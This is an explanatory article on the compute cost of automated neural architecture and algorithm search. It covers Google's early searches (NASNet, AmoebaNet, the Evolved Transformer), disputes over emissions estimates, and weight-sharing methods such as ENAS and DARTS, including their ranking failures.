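# The compute cost of automated architecture and algorithm search, and whether cheaper methods make it practical

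## What automated search is and how its cost is counted

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers used in that arithmetic. A learning algorithm runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the errors. Before training, people normally choose the architecture (how many layers the network has, how wide they are, what operation each performs and how they connect) and the learning algorithm, the rule that turns errors into adjustments. In automated search, a program makes either choice by proposing many designs, testing each one and keeping the best.

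Automated search was originally meant to save labour. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in the survey *Neural Architecture Search*, describe design by hand as slow and prone to error. Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, point out that the best image classifiers of the mid-2010s took hundreds of researchers years of work. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in a later survey, *Neural Architecture Search*, date the first attempts to automate that work to the late 1980s. These attempts drew little attention until 2016, when Google researchers published a search that had used 800 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most networks train) for two to four weeks, depending on the account. Few other organisations could afford to repeat it.

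### The three parts of a search

Elsken and colleagues divide every search into three parts. One is the search space, the set of all designs the search can propose. Each design is a candidate. *pTNAS* (2024), a search method for networks that process tables of data, gives a small example: six layers, each with one of five possible widths, make 5⁶ = 15,625 candidates. Most spaces are far bigger. White and colleagues put the common ones at from a few thousand candidates to more than 10²⁰. Designers can shrink a space by building in what they already know to work, which makes good candidates easier to find and surprising ones less likely.

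The second part is the method that picks the next candidate, and the third is evaluation, which scores one candidate. Evaluation usually means training the candidate and measuring its accuracy on examples held back from training. Full training takes a lot of compute, so most searches score candidates on a proxy task, which uses a smaller model, less data or a shorter run. A candidate that wins on the proxy task transfers if it also wins on the real task or at a larger size. Searches in which a large language model writes the candidates as code have the same three parts. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes an algorithm that selects past candidates, a model that takes them as input and writes a new one, and an evaluator that scores it.

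Random search, the simplest method, draws candidates at random, trains each and keeps the best. White and colleagues note that the best of *k* draws ranks, on average, in the top 100/*k* percent of the space, so 1,000 draws reach roughly the top 0.1 percent however large the space is. How good that design is depends on how many good designs the space contains. If only one design in a billion works, almost all of the top 0.1 percent are worthless. A more sophisticated method is useful only if it finds better designs than random search does in the same space on the same budget.

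Evolutionary search creates new candidates by modifying networks it has already tested. In the version that Real and colleagues ran in 2017, a computer picked two networks at random from a population of about 1,000 and deleted the less accurate one. It copied the better one, changed the copy in one random way (adding a layer, say), trained it, scored it and added it to the population. More accurate networks are copied more often, so new candidates tend to resemble them.

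### The cost identity

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, proposed that the cost of a machine learning result grows with the product of three quantities: the cost of processing one example, the number of examples, and the number of experiments. For a search it helps to split the bill differently:

**total cost = number of candidates × (cost of proposing one + cost of evaluating one) + cost of confirming the winner at full scale**

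Suppose a search tries 1,000 candidates. Using a language model to write each one costs $1. Evaluating each candidate takes two hours on a GPU that rents for $2 an hour, which adds $4. Confirming the best candidate takes another 1,000 GPU-hours, or $2,000. The total is $7,000, and there are four ways to reduce it.

| Change | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 × ($1 + $4) + $2,000 | $7,000 |
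| Half as many candidates | 500 × ($1 + $4) + $2,000 | $4,500 |
| Evaluations a quarter as long | 1,000 × ($1 + $1) + $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Proposals at a tenth of the price | 1,000 × ($0.10 + $4) + $2,000 | $6,100 |
| GPU time at half the price | 1,000 × ($1 + $2) + $1,000 | $4,000 |
| All four together | 500 × ($0.10 + $0.50) + $1,000 | $1,300 |

Only cheaper hardware touches the last term. Once all four savings are in place, confirmation makes up more than three quarters of what remains.

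Which term dominates varies a great deal between searches. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, trained 20,000 small networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days, or just under four GPU-hours each. Proposing a candidate took almost no compute because each proposal was a random edit. They then enlarged the best 20 networks and trained each for 600 passes through the data instead of 25. Even ignoring the networks' larger size, this added about 75 GPU-days to the 3,150 the search had already used.

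For language models, a search can use less compute than the training runs outside it. *Primer* (2021), a search for better language-model architectures, used 1,145.8 chip-days on TPU v2, an early generation of Google's processor for neural networks. Two large training runs outside the search each took 71,800 chip-hours on the newer, faster TPU v4. Together, those two runs took about 6,000 chip-days, about five times as many as the search.

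When a language model writes the candidates, the cost of proposing them is no longer negligible. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), one search for game-playing programs went through about 6,400 candidates and used roughly $5,400 of language-model time at list prices, or 84 cents per candidate.

### GPU-days, operations and dollars

A GPU-day is one GPU running for one day, and a processor-hour is one processor running for one hour. Both are easy to report but hard to compare, because chips differ in speed. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) report in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the same training job took 3.5 days on eight P100 GPUs, 0.81 days on eight TPU v2 chips and 0.25 days on eight TPU v4 chips. Those times equal 28, 6.5 and 2 chip-days. A GPU-day from 2017 and one from 2026 are also different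 amounts of computation, so adding them or taking their ratio means little without a conversion.

Manufacturers' specifications are not enough to make that conversion. On paper the TPU v2 is 2.4 times as fast as the P100, but it finished this job 4.3 times as fast because it ran much closer to its theoretical peak than the P100 did.

Schwartz and colleagues recommend counting floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications, which avoids the problem because the count stays the same on any chip. For a search, the count has to cover every candidate, including the discarded ones. The 2017 evolutionary search that produced Real and colleagues' best network took 4 × 10²⁰ operations, which they call a coarse estimate because it leaves out steps such as loading data. Operation counts also ignore memory and vary with the quality of the code.

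Mistakes about what a search ran can matter more than the choice of unit. Patterson and colleagues describe a Google search for a translation architecture, the Evolved Transformer, that ran on 200 TPU v2 chips for 6.8 days, performed 2.91 × 10²¹ operations and used 7.5 megawatt-hours of electricity. Outside researchers had earlier made an energy estimate that was 18.7 times too high, even for an average data centre, because they assumed that every candidate trained on the full-size task, when the search had used a small proxy. Press reports then counted the search as part of training a single model, although one search can serve many. The Google team estimated that using the resulting architecture in one chatbot saved about 15 times the search's emissions.

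Dollars are the only unit that covers the full cost of a search driven by a language model. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) reports about four days on 16 GPUs per task plus roughly $2,500 in language-model fees, which GPU-days can't measure. Because prices change, some researchers report tokens, the fragments of words in which providers measure and bill text.

### What each saving can cost in reliability

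Trying fewer candidates requires a better way of choosing them. Wen, Liu and colleagues report in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* that training all 423,624 networks in one standard benchmark would take about 25 years on a TPU. They trained 172 randomly chosen networks, fitted a small model that predicts accuracy from a network's design, then trained only the candidates it ranked highest. Their method needed about 23 times fewer trained networks than evolutionary search did.

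One search method can outperform another by luck. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three language-model search methods 40 times each on five tasks. On one task, planning data broadcasts between cloud regions, the method that ranked last on a single run ranked first when each method kept its best result from 40. Most published comparisons use only one to three runs. *AgentDiscover* cites a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies on equal budgets in which none was reliably better than a simple baseline. Some of the apparent savings from clever search are therefore probably noise.

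Using less compute to evaluate each candidate saves the most but, on the evidence so far, also carries the most risk. A search can train candidates briefly, on part of the data or at reduced size. It can also start many candidates and repeatedly drop the weakest as training continues, which is called successive halving. Some methods score a network in under five seconds without training it, though White and colleagues report that counting a network's parameters (its weights) does surprisingly well against them. A score from a reduced evaluation, or proxy, can be far too low without harming the search if it ranks the candidates correctly. Elsken and colleagues warn that the ranking can change dramatically when the proxy differs too much from the full evaluation.

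Researchers can test a small-scale proxy directly by ranking the same options twice, once with the proxy and once with large runs. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) does this for 23 recipes for training data, comparing the order that small models give with the order from a larger model tuned separately for each recipe. However, this check requires the large runs that the proxy was meant to avoid. The central point of *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) is that small experiments alone cannot establish that a result holds at scale. The paper cites successes, including a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers predicted its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. It also cites scaling predictions that held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. If an ability appears only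 above a certain model size, tests on smaller models cannot detect it.

Search makes a weak proxy less reliable because it selects whatever scores well, including candidates the proxy overrates. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a low-compute scoring model on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein and let a search optimise against it. The predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. An exact scorer can also fail if it checks the wrong thing. In experiments by Oved and colleagues, one program beat every earlier result on a scheduling task about fourfold by scheduling only one of 100 transactions.

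It is safer to use the low-compute score only to choose which candidates to test for real. On five engineering and scientific tasks, Liu and colleagues used this approach to achieve 99 percent of the improvement of an ordinary search with 59 percent fewer real evaluations. How much time this saves depends on the task. Checking a new matrix-multiplication method takes less than a millisecond, while testing a battery-charging scheme on physical cells takes about four days.

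Smaller language models or shorter prompts make proposals cheaper. *SpecEvo* (2026) uses lightweight models with occasional help from a frontier model, and reports better results for the money than methods built around a single frontier model. But using too cheap a model can make the results worse. In the wireless study, the quality of the algorithms depended strongly on the model that wrote them.

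In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per proposal, because each prompt includes earlier programs. Prompting the model afresh with only the task description used 4,000 to 6,000. At equal token budgets, evolutionary search won by 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It won by 23 to 28 percent in the other three, all on a single geometry problem where repeated editing kept improving the results. Evolutionary search was still improving when the comparison stopped, so its real advantage may be somewhat larger.

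Using cheaper hardware is the least risky way to cut the cost of a search, because the same training run gives much the same result on any chip. But a chip with little memory limits the size of the candidates, and a search that rewards speed on one processor may find designs that are fast only on that processor.

Someone who wants a better image classifier for a phone can train the winning design at full size and check whether the savings led the search to a worse one. Developers of the largest language models mostly cannot, because training one takes tens of thousands of GPUs. König and colleagues note that developers must settle design decisions for models they can train only once. It is an open question which of the four savings still work when the goal is an improvement that matters at large scale and hardly anyone can afford the training run to confirm it.

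## Google's first architecture searches, 2016 to 2019

The 2016 search that made the field famous used hardly any of these methods for reducing compute. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained each of 12,800 candidates separately, on the same image dataset the final network was meant to classify. Over the next three years, their colleagues at Google ran three more large searches and cut the processor time per candidate from about a day or two to between two and four hours, mostly by training smaller candidates for less time.

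### A network that writes networks

Zoph and Le observed that a string of symbols can describe a network's structure, so a model that generates strings can propose networks. Their model, called the controller, was a small recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time and feeds each item into the next step. For each layer of an image classifier, it chose the height, width and number of the filters (small grids of weights that slide over the image) from four options each. This gives 64 possible layers and about 10²⁷ possible networks of 15 layers. The controller also chose which earlier layers should connect directly to the current one, so the real number was far larger.

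A GPU then built the network and trained it for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. After each epoch, it measured the network's accuracy on another 5,000 images. The controller's reward was the highest accuracy from the last five epochs, cubed. Cubing widens the gaps between good candidates, so accuracies of 90 and 94 percent become rewards of 0.73 and 0.83.

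Networks normally learn by following the slope of their error, but there is no slope between a layer with 36 filters and a layer with 48. Zoph and Le therefore used REINFORCE, Ronald Williams's 1992 rule for estimating from samples how a change in the controller's weights would change the average reward:

**∇J(θ) ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) × (Rₖ − b)**

Here θ is the controller's weights, J is the average reward and m is the number of candidates in a batch. The inner sum runs over the choices a₁, a₂ and so on that make up candidate k, P is the probability the controller gave each choice, and Rₖ is the candidate's reward. The baseline b is a running average of earlier results. The update makes every choice in a candidate more likely if the candidate's reward is above the baseline, and less likely if it is below.

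Subtracting the baseline b makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it. The estimate is still noisy, because the rule gives every choice in a network the same credit, good or bad. Working out which choices mattered takes many more candidates, which is one reason the method needed so much compute. Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, each training eight candidates at a time, so 800 networks trained at once on 800 GPUs. They started with six-layer networks and allowed two more layers after every 1,600 candidates.

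After the search had tried 12,800 candidates, Zoph and Le took the most accurate network, tuned its training settings and trained it fully. Their best test error was 3.65 percent, compared with 3.74 percent for DenseNet, a leading human design that ran slightly slower. A newer DenseNet variant reached 3.46 percent with about a third fewer parameters, though Zoph and Le considered the comparison inexact because the variant used a parameter-saving type of layer that their network did not.

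The 3.65 percent error roughly matched that of the best human-designed networks, but people also contributed a good deal to it. The researchers had decided where to put two pooling layers, which shrink the image, and had grouped the other layers into blocks of three. Within those limits, the controller designed a network with an error of 4.47 percent, which fell to 3.65 percent only after the researchers added 40 filters to every layer. Without pooling, the controller's best design had an error of 5.50 percent.

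The method did better on language. Zoph and Le used it to design a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of a recurrent network, for predicting the next word in Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts, fell from the previous best of 66.0 to 62.4. The controller also clearly beat a random-search baseline on this task. When they put the cell into Google's translation system, which engineers had tuned for an older cell, the system gained 0.5 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale for overlap with human translations. The gain was modest, but it was early evidence that a design found on a small task could transfer.

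### The figure of 22,400 GPU-days

Zoph and Le did not report how long their search took. The usual figure of 22,400 GPU-days comes from a footnote in the follow-up paper by Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, which reports that the search used 800 Nvidia K40 GPUs for 28 days. The footnote mislabels the total as "22,400 GPU-hours". It also lists the newer search, which used 500 GPUs for four days, as 2,000 GPU-hours instead of GPU-days. Both printed totals are therefore too low by a factor of 24.

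A later survey of the field gives the duration as two weeks, which halves the total:

- **28 days:** 22,400 GPU-days ÷ 12,800 candidates = 1.75 GPU-days, or 42 GPU-hours per candidate
- **14 days:** 11,200 GPU-days ÷ 12,800 candidates = 0.875 GPU-days, or 21 GPU-hours per candidate

The longer duration has better support, since Zoph and Le also co-wrote the follow-up paper. But they had tried three versions of the CIFAR-10 search, and it is unclear from the footnote whether the 28 days covered one version or all of them. Either way, each candidate took a lot of GPU time. In Google's 2018 evolutionary search, a candidate took just under four hours for 25 epochs on the same model of GPU. At that rate, 50 epochs would take less than eight hours. Larger candidates probably explain much of the remaining gap, and some GPUs may have been idle until the slowest of a controller's eight networks finished.

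In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) used cloud prices of $0.43 to $1.46 an hour for the P100, a faster GPU than the K40. At those rates, 22,400 GPU-days would have cost roughly $230,000 to $785,000, though newer chips would need far fewer hours for the same work.

### NASNet: designing one part and repeating it

CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet, the standard test for large image classifiers, has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and networks of the time processed them at about 300 by 300. Training thousands of candidates on ImageNet would have taken far more compute than the 2016 search. Zoph and colleagues noticed that the best human designs repeated one module many times, so they used CIFAR-10 to search only for a module and decided by hand how to stack copies of it.

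Their module, called a cell, came in two kinds. A normal cell keeps the image the same size, and a reduction cell halves its height and width. Each cell has five blocks. To design a block, the controller picks two earlier outputs, an operation for each from a list of 13, and a way to combine the results. It makes five choices for each of five blocks in two cells, or 50 in all, however deep the final network is. An engineer can stack a few cells for a phone or many for ImageNet, then train the whole network from scratch.

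The search ran for four days on 500 P100 GPUs, or 2,000 GPU-days. It tried 20,000 candidates, more than in 2016, but each was a short stack of cells that trained for only 20 epochs. Each candidate took 2.4 GPU-hours on average. The researchers then trained the best 250 fully on CIFAR-10 before choosing a winner, so a design could not win just by learning quickly in its short run.

The winner, NASNet, transferred well to ImageNet, where it classified 82.7 percent of images correctly. That was 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design, with 28 percent fewer operations. A then-unpublished human design had the same accuracy but needed almost twice the operations. A small NASNet for phones reached 74.0 percent, about three points above human designs that needed a similar amount of computation.

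On CIFAR-10 the benefit of the architecture is harder to see. NASNet's record error of 2.40 percent depended on cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. Without cutout the same network had an error of 2.97 percent, slightly worse than the 2.86 percent of Shake-Shake, a human-designed network of similar size.

Zoph and colleagues also tested how much the controller contributed by making the same choices at random. After 20 epochs of training, the best random candidate was a little over one percentage point less accurate than the controller's best. They called random search "a difficult baseline to beat" and acknowledged that the controller's lead was smaller than in 2016. They attributed this to a well-constructed search space. They had filled it with operations already popular in the research literature and arranged the cells in a pattern known to work, so even a random candidate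 was likely to be decent.

### AmoebaNet: removing the oldest network

The 2018 search by Real and colleagues used the NASNet search space but replaced the controller with evolution. It worked much like the 2017 evolutionary search, but with a population of 100 and samples of 25. It copied the best network in each sample and changed the copy, usually by rewiring a connection or swapping an operation. To make room for the new network, it deleted the oldest one in the population, however accurate, where standard evolution would delete the worst one in the sample. Real and colleagues called this regularized evolution.

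Real and colleagues conjectured that deleting the oldest networks, even good ones, helps because accuracy scores are noisy. Two training runs of one architecture give somewhat different results, so a mediocre design sometimes scores well by luck. If the search removes only weak networks, a lucky one can remain throughout and fill the population with its descendants. Removing the oldest instead means that a design lasts only if its copies repeatedly train well. In small experiments, this usually gave better results. It also helped on an artificial problem in which noise was the only difficulty.

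The search took 3,150 GPU-days, about a seventh of the 22,400 used in 2016, and the two totals are directly comparable because both searches ran on K40s. This also supports Zoph and colleagues' estimate that NASNet's method was about seven times as efficient as the 2016 one. NASNet's search used about an eleventh as many GPU-days as the 2016 search, but part of that reduction came from using a faster GPU.

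The 3,150 GPU-days covered only a single run. To compare methods fairly, Real and colleagues ran evolution, the controller and random search five times each, with 20,000 candidates per run. If every run used the same amount of compute, the 15 runs would total roughly 47,000 GPU-days, twice the 2016 figure. Evolution improved faster early on, but the controller had caught up by the end, and both beat random search. The evolved networks also needed fewer operations than the controller's at similar accuracy.

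AmoebaNet, the best evolved network, scored 82.8 percent on ImageNet, compared with 82.7 percent for a NASNet of about the same size. Two very different search methods produced these nearly equal scores, which again suggests that the search space mattered more than the method. AmoebaNet's record of 83.9 percent came from enlarging the network more than fivefold.

### The Evolved Transformer

By 2019 the most important architecture in language processing was the Transformer, which Google researchers had introduced in 2017 and which still underlies large language models. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used evolution to look for a better version, scoring candidates on English-to-German translation. The search went back to deleting the weakest network in each sample.

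Full training of one candidate took ten hours on a TPU v2 chip. To shorten this, So and colleagues tried using only part of the data, and stopping training very early, but neither predicted how a candidate would do on the full task. They settled on a series of hurdles. Each candidate first trained for 60,000 steps (updates of the weights). After the first 5,000 candidates, any new one that beat the population's average received another 60,000 steps. After 10,000 candidates, those that also cleared a second, higher hurdle received 120,000 more. Over 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates never cleared the first hurdle. The search used 979 million steps, compared with the 3.6 billion needed to train every candidate for the maximum.

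The search also depended on a human design, because So and colleagues included the original Transformer in the starting population. When they started trial searches from random networks instead, the best models they found were worse than the Transformer.

The Evolved Transformer matched the largest original Transformer with 37.6 percent fewer parameters. Its advantage shrank as the models grew, from 0.7 BLEU at 7 million parameters to 0.2 at just over 200 million. The researchers thought overfitting might be the cause, and they regained some of the advantage by adding layers instead of widening them. Still, the pattern suggests that improvements found by searching with small models may shrink when applied to large ones.

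| Search | Processors | Days | Processor-days | Candidates | Processor-hours per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, if 28 days | 800 K40 | 28 | 22,400 | 12,800 | 42 |
| Zoph and Le, if 14 days | 800 K40 | 14 | 11,200 | 12,800 | 21 |
| NASNet | 500 P100 | 4 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2.4 |
| AmoebaNet | 450 K40 | about 7 | 3,150 | 20,000 | 3.8 |
| Evolved Transformer | 200 TPU v2 | 6.8 | 1,360 | 15,000 | 2.2 |

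### The five-cars estimate

The Evolved Transformer search became notorious for its energy use. Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst multiplied its 979 million steps by the time the big Transformer needs per step on eight P100 GPUs, which gave 274,120 hours on that hardware. Using average US figures for data centres and electricity, they calculated emissions of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars emit in their lifetimes, including fuel.

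In 2021 Patterson and colleagues put the real figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. They worked at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, and included all three of the search's authors. Their corrections multiply together:

| Correction | Estimate divided by | Tonnes left |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | | 284 |
| Each step processed an eighth as much text | 8 | 35.5 |
| Candidates were the base size, not the big one | 2.3 | 15.2 |
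| The search ran on TPU v2 chips, not P100s | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Google's data centre wasted less energy than average | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Only the first two corrections, which together account for a factor of 18.7, fix a mistake about what the search had run. The mistake was easy to make because So and colleagues had written that they could not find an adequate proxy task, and had scattered the details of the smaller model and batches through their paper, as Patterson and colleagues acknowledged. The other corrections arise because Strubell and colleagues had estimated what the search would emit on ordinary GPUs in an average US data centre, whereas Google had used its own chips in an efficient one.

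Strubell and colleagues had published nearly the right processor time. Their table has two rows for the same search, one giving 274,120 hours on eight GPUs, at a cloud price of $0.9 million to $3.2 million, and the other giving 32,623 hours on a single TPU v2, at $44,000 to $147,000. Google later counted 32,633 hours. The emissions estimate used the GPU row because a TPU's power draw was not public. Outsiders still have to trust Google's power measurements, but they can work out the chip-hours from the 2019 paper.

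They estimated that the search had used about $150,000 of computing to improve the best translation score by 0.1 BLEU, so their objection to the price did not depend on the GPU row.

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, including Strubell, 2025) traced how the emissions estimate spread. One of the 2019 authors posted the table on Twitter, and *MIT Technology Review*, *Forbes* and others reported on it. Soon people were citing "five cars" as the emissions from training any AI model. Of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use that the researchers checked in April 2025, nine still applied the figure to language models.

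The five-cars estimate was always far too high for ordinary training, since the smallest run in the 2019 paper emitted 26 pounds (12 kilograms) of carbon dioxide equivalent. The largest models now emit far more than the estimate. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 models, which is 40 times the five-cars estimate and about 3,600 times Google's figure for the search.

### How reuse spreads the cost

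The energy used per model also depends on how many models share one search. If a search uses energy *S* and its result saves energy *s* in each training run that uses it, the total savings equal the search energy after *S/s* runs.

According to Patterson and colleagues, training a translation model on TPU v2 chips took about 40 kilowatt-hours with the big Transformer and 30 with an Evolved Transformer of slightly higher accuracy. At a saving of 10 kilowatt-hours per run, it would take about 750 runs to offset the 7.5 megawatt-hours used by the search that found the new design. Their estimate of a 15-fold saving comes from a single, much larger run, in which training Google's chatbot Meena with the new design avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions.

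The Meena estimate deserves some caution because So and colleagues had tested translation models with less than a tenth of Meena's 2.6 billion parameters, and the new design's advantage was already shrinking at the largest sizes they tested.

Image classifiers are further evidence of reuse. The NASNet cell came from one search on CIFAR-10 and was then used in networks for ImageNet, phones and object detection, where it beat the previous best published result by four points. By 2021 developers had made more than 4,000 copies of the code for EfficientNet and EfficientDet, two later families of Google networks also found by architecture search. Many copies were probably never used, but if 4,000 projects had split even the 22,400 GPU-days of the 2016 search, each project's share would have been 5.6 GPU-days.

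Reusing an architecture that a search has found does not help a group that cannot afford to run the search. Researchers cut the cost of searching by as much as a thousandfold by letting candidate models share weights. One run of the Transformer search in *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) cost about $1,250, compared with up to $150,000 for the Evolved Transformer.

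## Sharing weights between candidates: ENAS, DARTS and the random-search test

Google's early searches trained each candidate from scratch and then discarded its weights. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) identified this as the main reason searches needed so much compute, and they had all candidates share the same weights instead. Their method, ENAS, took less than half a GPU-day, compared with 2,000 for NASNet. DARTS, which followed four months later, used ordinary gradient-based training instead of trying separate candidates, and took about four GPU-days. Both methods found networks almost as accurate as Google's. Within a year, however, two research groups reported that choosing architectures at random from the same search spaces worked about as well.

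### ENAS: one network that contains every candidate

Suppose a network has five layers and each layer can perform one of five operations. That makes 5⁵ = 3,125 candidates, but only 25 pairings of a layer with an operation. ENAS builds one large network containing all 25 pairings, each with its own weights. A candidate is a path through this network that uses one operation per layer. Candidates with the same operation in the same layer share the weights for it, so training one candidate partly trains all the others that overlap with it. In the search for image-classifier cells, one such network covered about 1.3 × 10¹¹ candidates.

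The search alternates between two phases. In the first, a controller like Zoph and Le's draws a new candidate for each batch of training images, and the search updates only the weights on that candidate's path. After one pass through the data, the second phase freezes the weights and trains the controller, typically for 2,000 steps. It scores each candidate the controller draws on a single batch of validation images, using the shared weights, and updates the controller with REINFORCE. At the end, Pham and colleagues drew several candidates from the controller, scored each on one batch and trained only the best from scratch.

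This search made 310 passes through the training data. NASNet's search had trained 20,000 candidates for 20 passes each, or 400,000 passes in total, about 1,300 times as many. Scoring a candidate now took one run of the network on a batch of images instead of hours of training.

ENAS found its cells in 0.45 days on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming GPU. Its network had a CIFAR-10 error of 2.89 percent with cutout, compared with 2.65 percent for a NASNet of similar size. Pham and colleagues attributed the gap to not having trained many finalists fully before choosing one, as was done for NASNet. They also list the 2016 search, whose two authors co-wrote the ENAS paper, at 21 to 28 days on 800 GPUs, which is further evidence against the 14-day figure.

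On Penn Treebank, ENAS found a recurrent cell in about ten hours and reported a perplexity of 55.8, well below the 62.4 of the 2016 search. Other researchers had trouble reproducing the ENAS result. The DARTS paper reports 63.1 using the public ENAS code and 58.6 after training the same cell with the DARTS settings.

### DARTS: replacing a choice with a mixture

ENAS still needed a controller that learned by trial and error, because there is no slope between one operation and another. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, created a slope by letting every connection in a cell perform all the available operations at once and add up the results in adjustable proportions. For an input *x*, a connection computes

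**ō(x) = Σₒ pₒ × o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)**

Here *o* stands for any of eight operations: four kinds of convolution (which slide filters over the image), two kinds of pooling, a skip connection that passes the input on unchanged, and a "zero" operation that means no connection. Each has an adjustable strength α. The formula for pₒ, known as a softmax, turns the strengths into positive proportions that add up to one. Three operations with strengths 1, 0 and −1 would contribute 67, 24 and 9 percent. The search designs two cells, each with 14 connections and eight strengths per connection, so 224 strengths describe the whole architecture. Gradient descent can adjust them all together.

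The strengths and the network's weights *w* depend on each other. The best weights differ from one architecture to another, and the value of an architecture depends on its trained weights. Liu and colleagues wrote this as two nested problems:

**minimise L_val(w\*(α), α) over α, where w\*(α) is the w that minimises L_train(w, α)**

L_train and L_val are the errors on the training and validation data. Solving the inner problem exactly would mean retraining the network after every small change to α. DARTS takes one training step instead and treats the result as the trained weights. It repeats two updates:

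1. Adjust α to reduce L_val(w − ξ∇L_train(w, α), α), where ξ is the size of the imagined training step and ∇ is the gradient with respect to *w*.
2. Adjust *w* to reduce L_train(w, α).

Setting ξ to zero skips the imagined step, which speeds up the search but produced worse networks (3.00 percent error instead of 2.76). Keeping the two datasets separate matters even more. When Liu and colleagues tuned strengths and weights together on all the data, the error rose to between 3.56 and 4.16 percent, worse than the 3.29 percent of their random-search baseline.

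A final network that kept the mixture would have to perform every operation on every connection. At each point in the cell where results are combined, DARTS therefore keeps only the two strongest incoming operations from different sources, ignoring "zero". It discards the other operations and all the weights, then trains the new network from scratch.

Each search took a day on one GPU. Liu and colleagues ran the search four times, then spent one GPU-day choosing among the four results and 1.5 GPU-days training the best one, a total of 6.5 GPU-days. The 2.76 percent error is an average over ten training runs. On ImageNet, the cell misclassified 26.7 percent of images, compared with 26.0 percent for NASNet and 25.5 percent for AmoebaNet at a similar size.

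DARTS has to hold all eight operations in memory, so its search used a network of eight narrow cells, while the final network had 20 wider ones. The search thus relied on two proxies, using a mixture of operations to stand in for separate candidates and a small network to stand in for the large one.

### Whether shared weights rank candidates correctly

Weight sharing saves compute only if a candidate that scores well with the shared weights also does well when trained separately. This may not hold, because thousands of candidates update the same weights in different ways, and the resulting weights may suit some candidates much better than others.

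Researchers usually test the assumption with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same candidates:

**τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs**

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, two rankings put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of pairs in the same order, so a τ of 0.2 means they agree on 60 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

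In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) shrank the recurrent-cell search space to 32 candidates and trained each one separately ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. They then ranked the same 32 using shared weights. Over ten attempts, the rank correlation (τ) between the two rankings averaged −0.004, so the shared weights gave no information about which cell was better. On NAS-Bench-101, a public table of accuracies for 423,624 small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, τ averaged 0.195.

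The table also let the researchers test ENAS without weight sharing, keeping everything else the same. With shared weights, the best network from ten ENAS runs ranked 96,939th, and the method had a 7 percent chance of beating random search on the same budget. When the controller received true accuracies from the table instead, its best network ranked 4,610th and its chance of beating random search rose to 90 percent. The controller could search well when given accurate scores, but weight sharing had produced inaccurate ones.

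Better training of the large network improves the ranking. Pourchot, Ducarouge and Sigaud (2020), in *To Share or Not To Share*, drew candidates uniformly, trained the shared weights for longer and recalibrated some of the network's internal statistics for each candidate. They got decent correlations in spaces with hundreds of thousands of networks. But using the shared weights to choose which networks to train rarely gave significantly better results than training random ones for the same time. Weight sharing did not always help most in the search spaces with the best correlations.

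One likely reason is that τ counts all pairs of candidates equally, while a search needs to be right only about the best few. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found that, among 64 candidates, the one ranked first using shared weights had a true rank of about 15 to 19. *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (2021) also found that the accuracy of the shared network had little correlation with the quality of the final architecture on two of three benchmarks.

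### Why DARTS fills networks with skip connections

DARTS can fail in its own way, by selecting skip connections almost everywhere. A skip connection has no weights and does no processing, so the resulting network is shallow and inaccurate.

In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) produced this failure in search spaces that should have been easier than the original. In one, the only options for each connection were a convolution and a skip. DARTS chose mostly skips, and the network's CIFAR-10 error was 4.42 percent. In another, they replaced the skip with an operation that outputs random noise, which a sensible search should never select. DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations in a cell, and the error rose to 6.95 percent.

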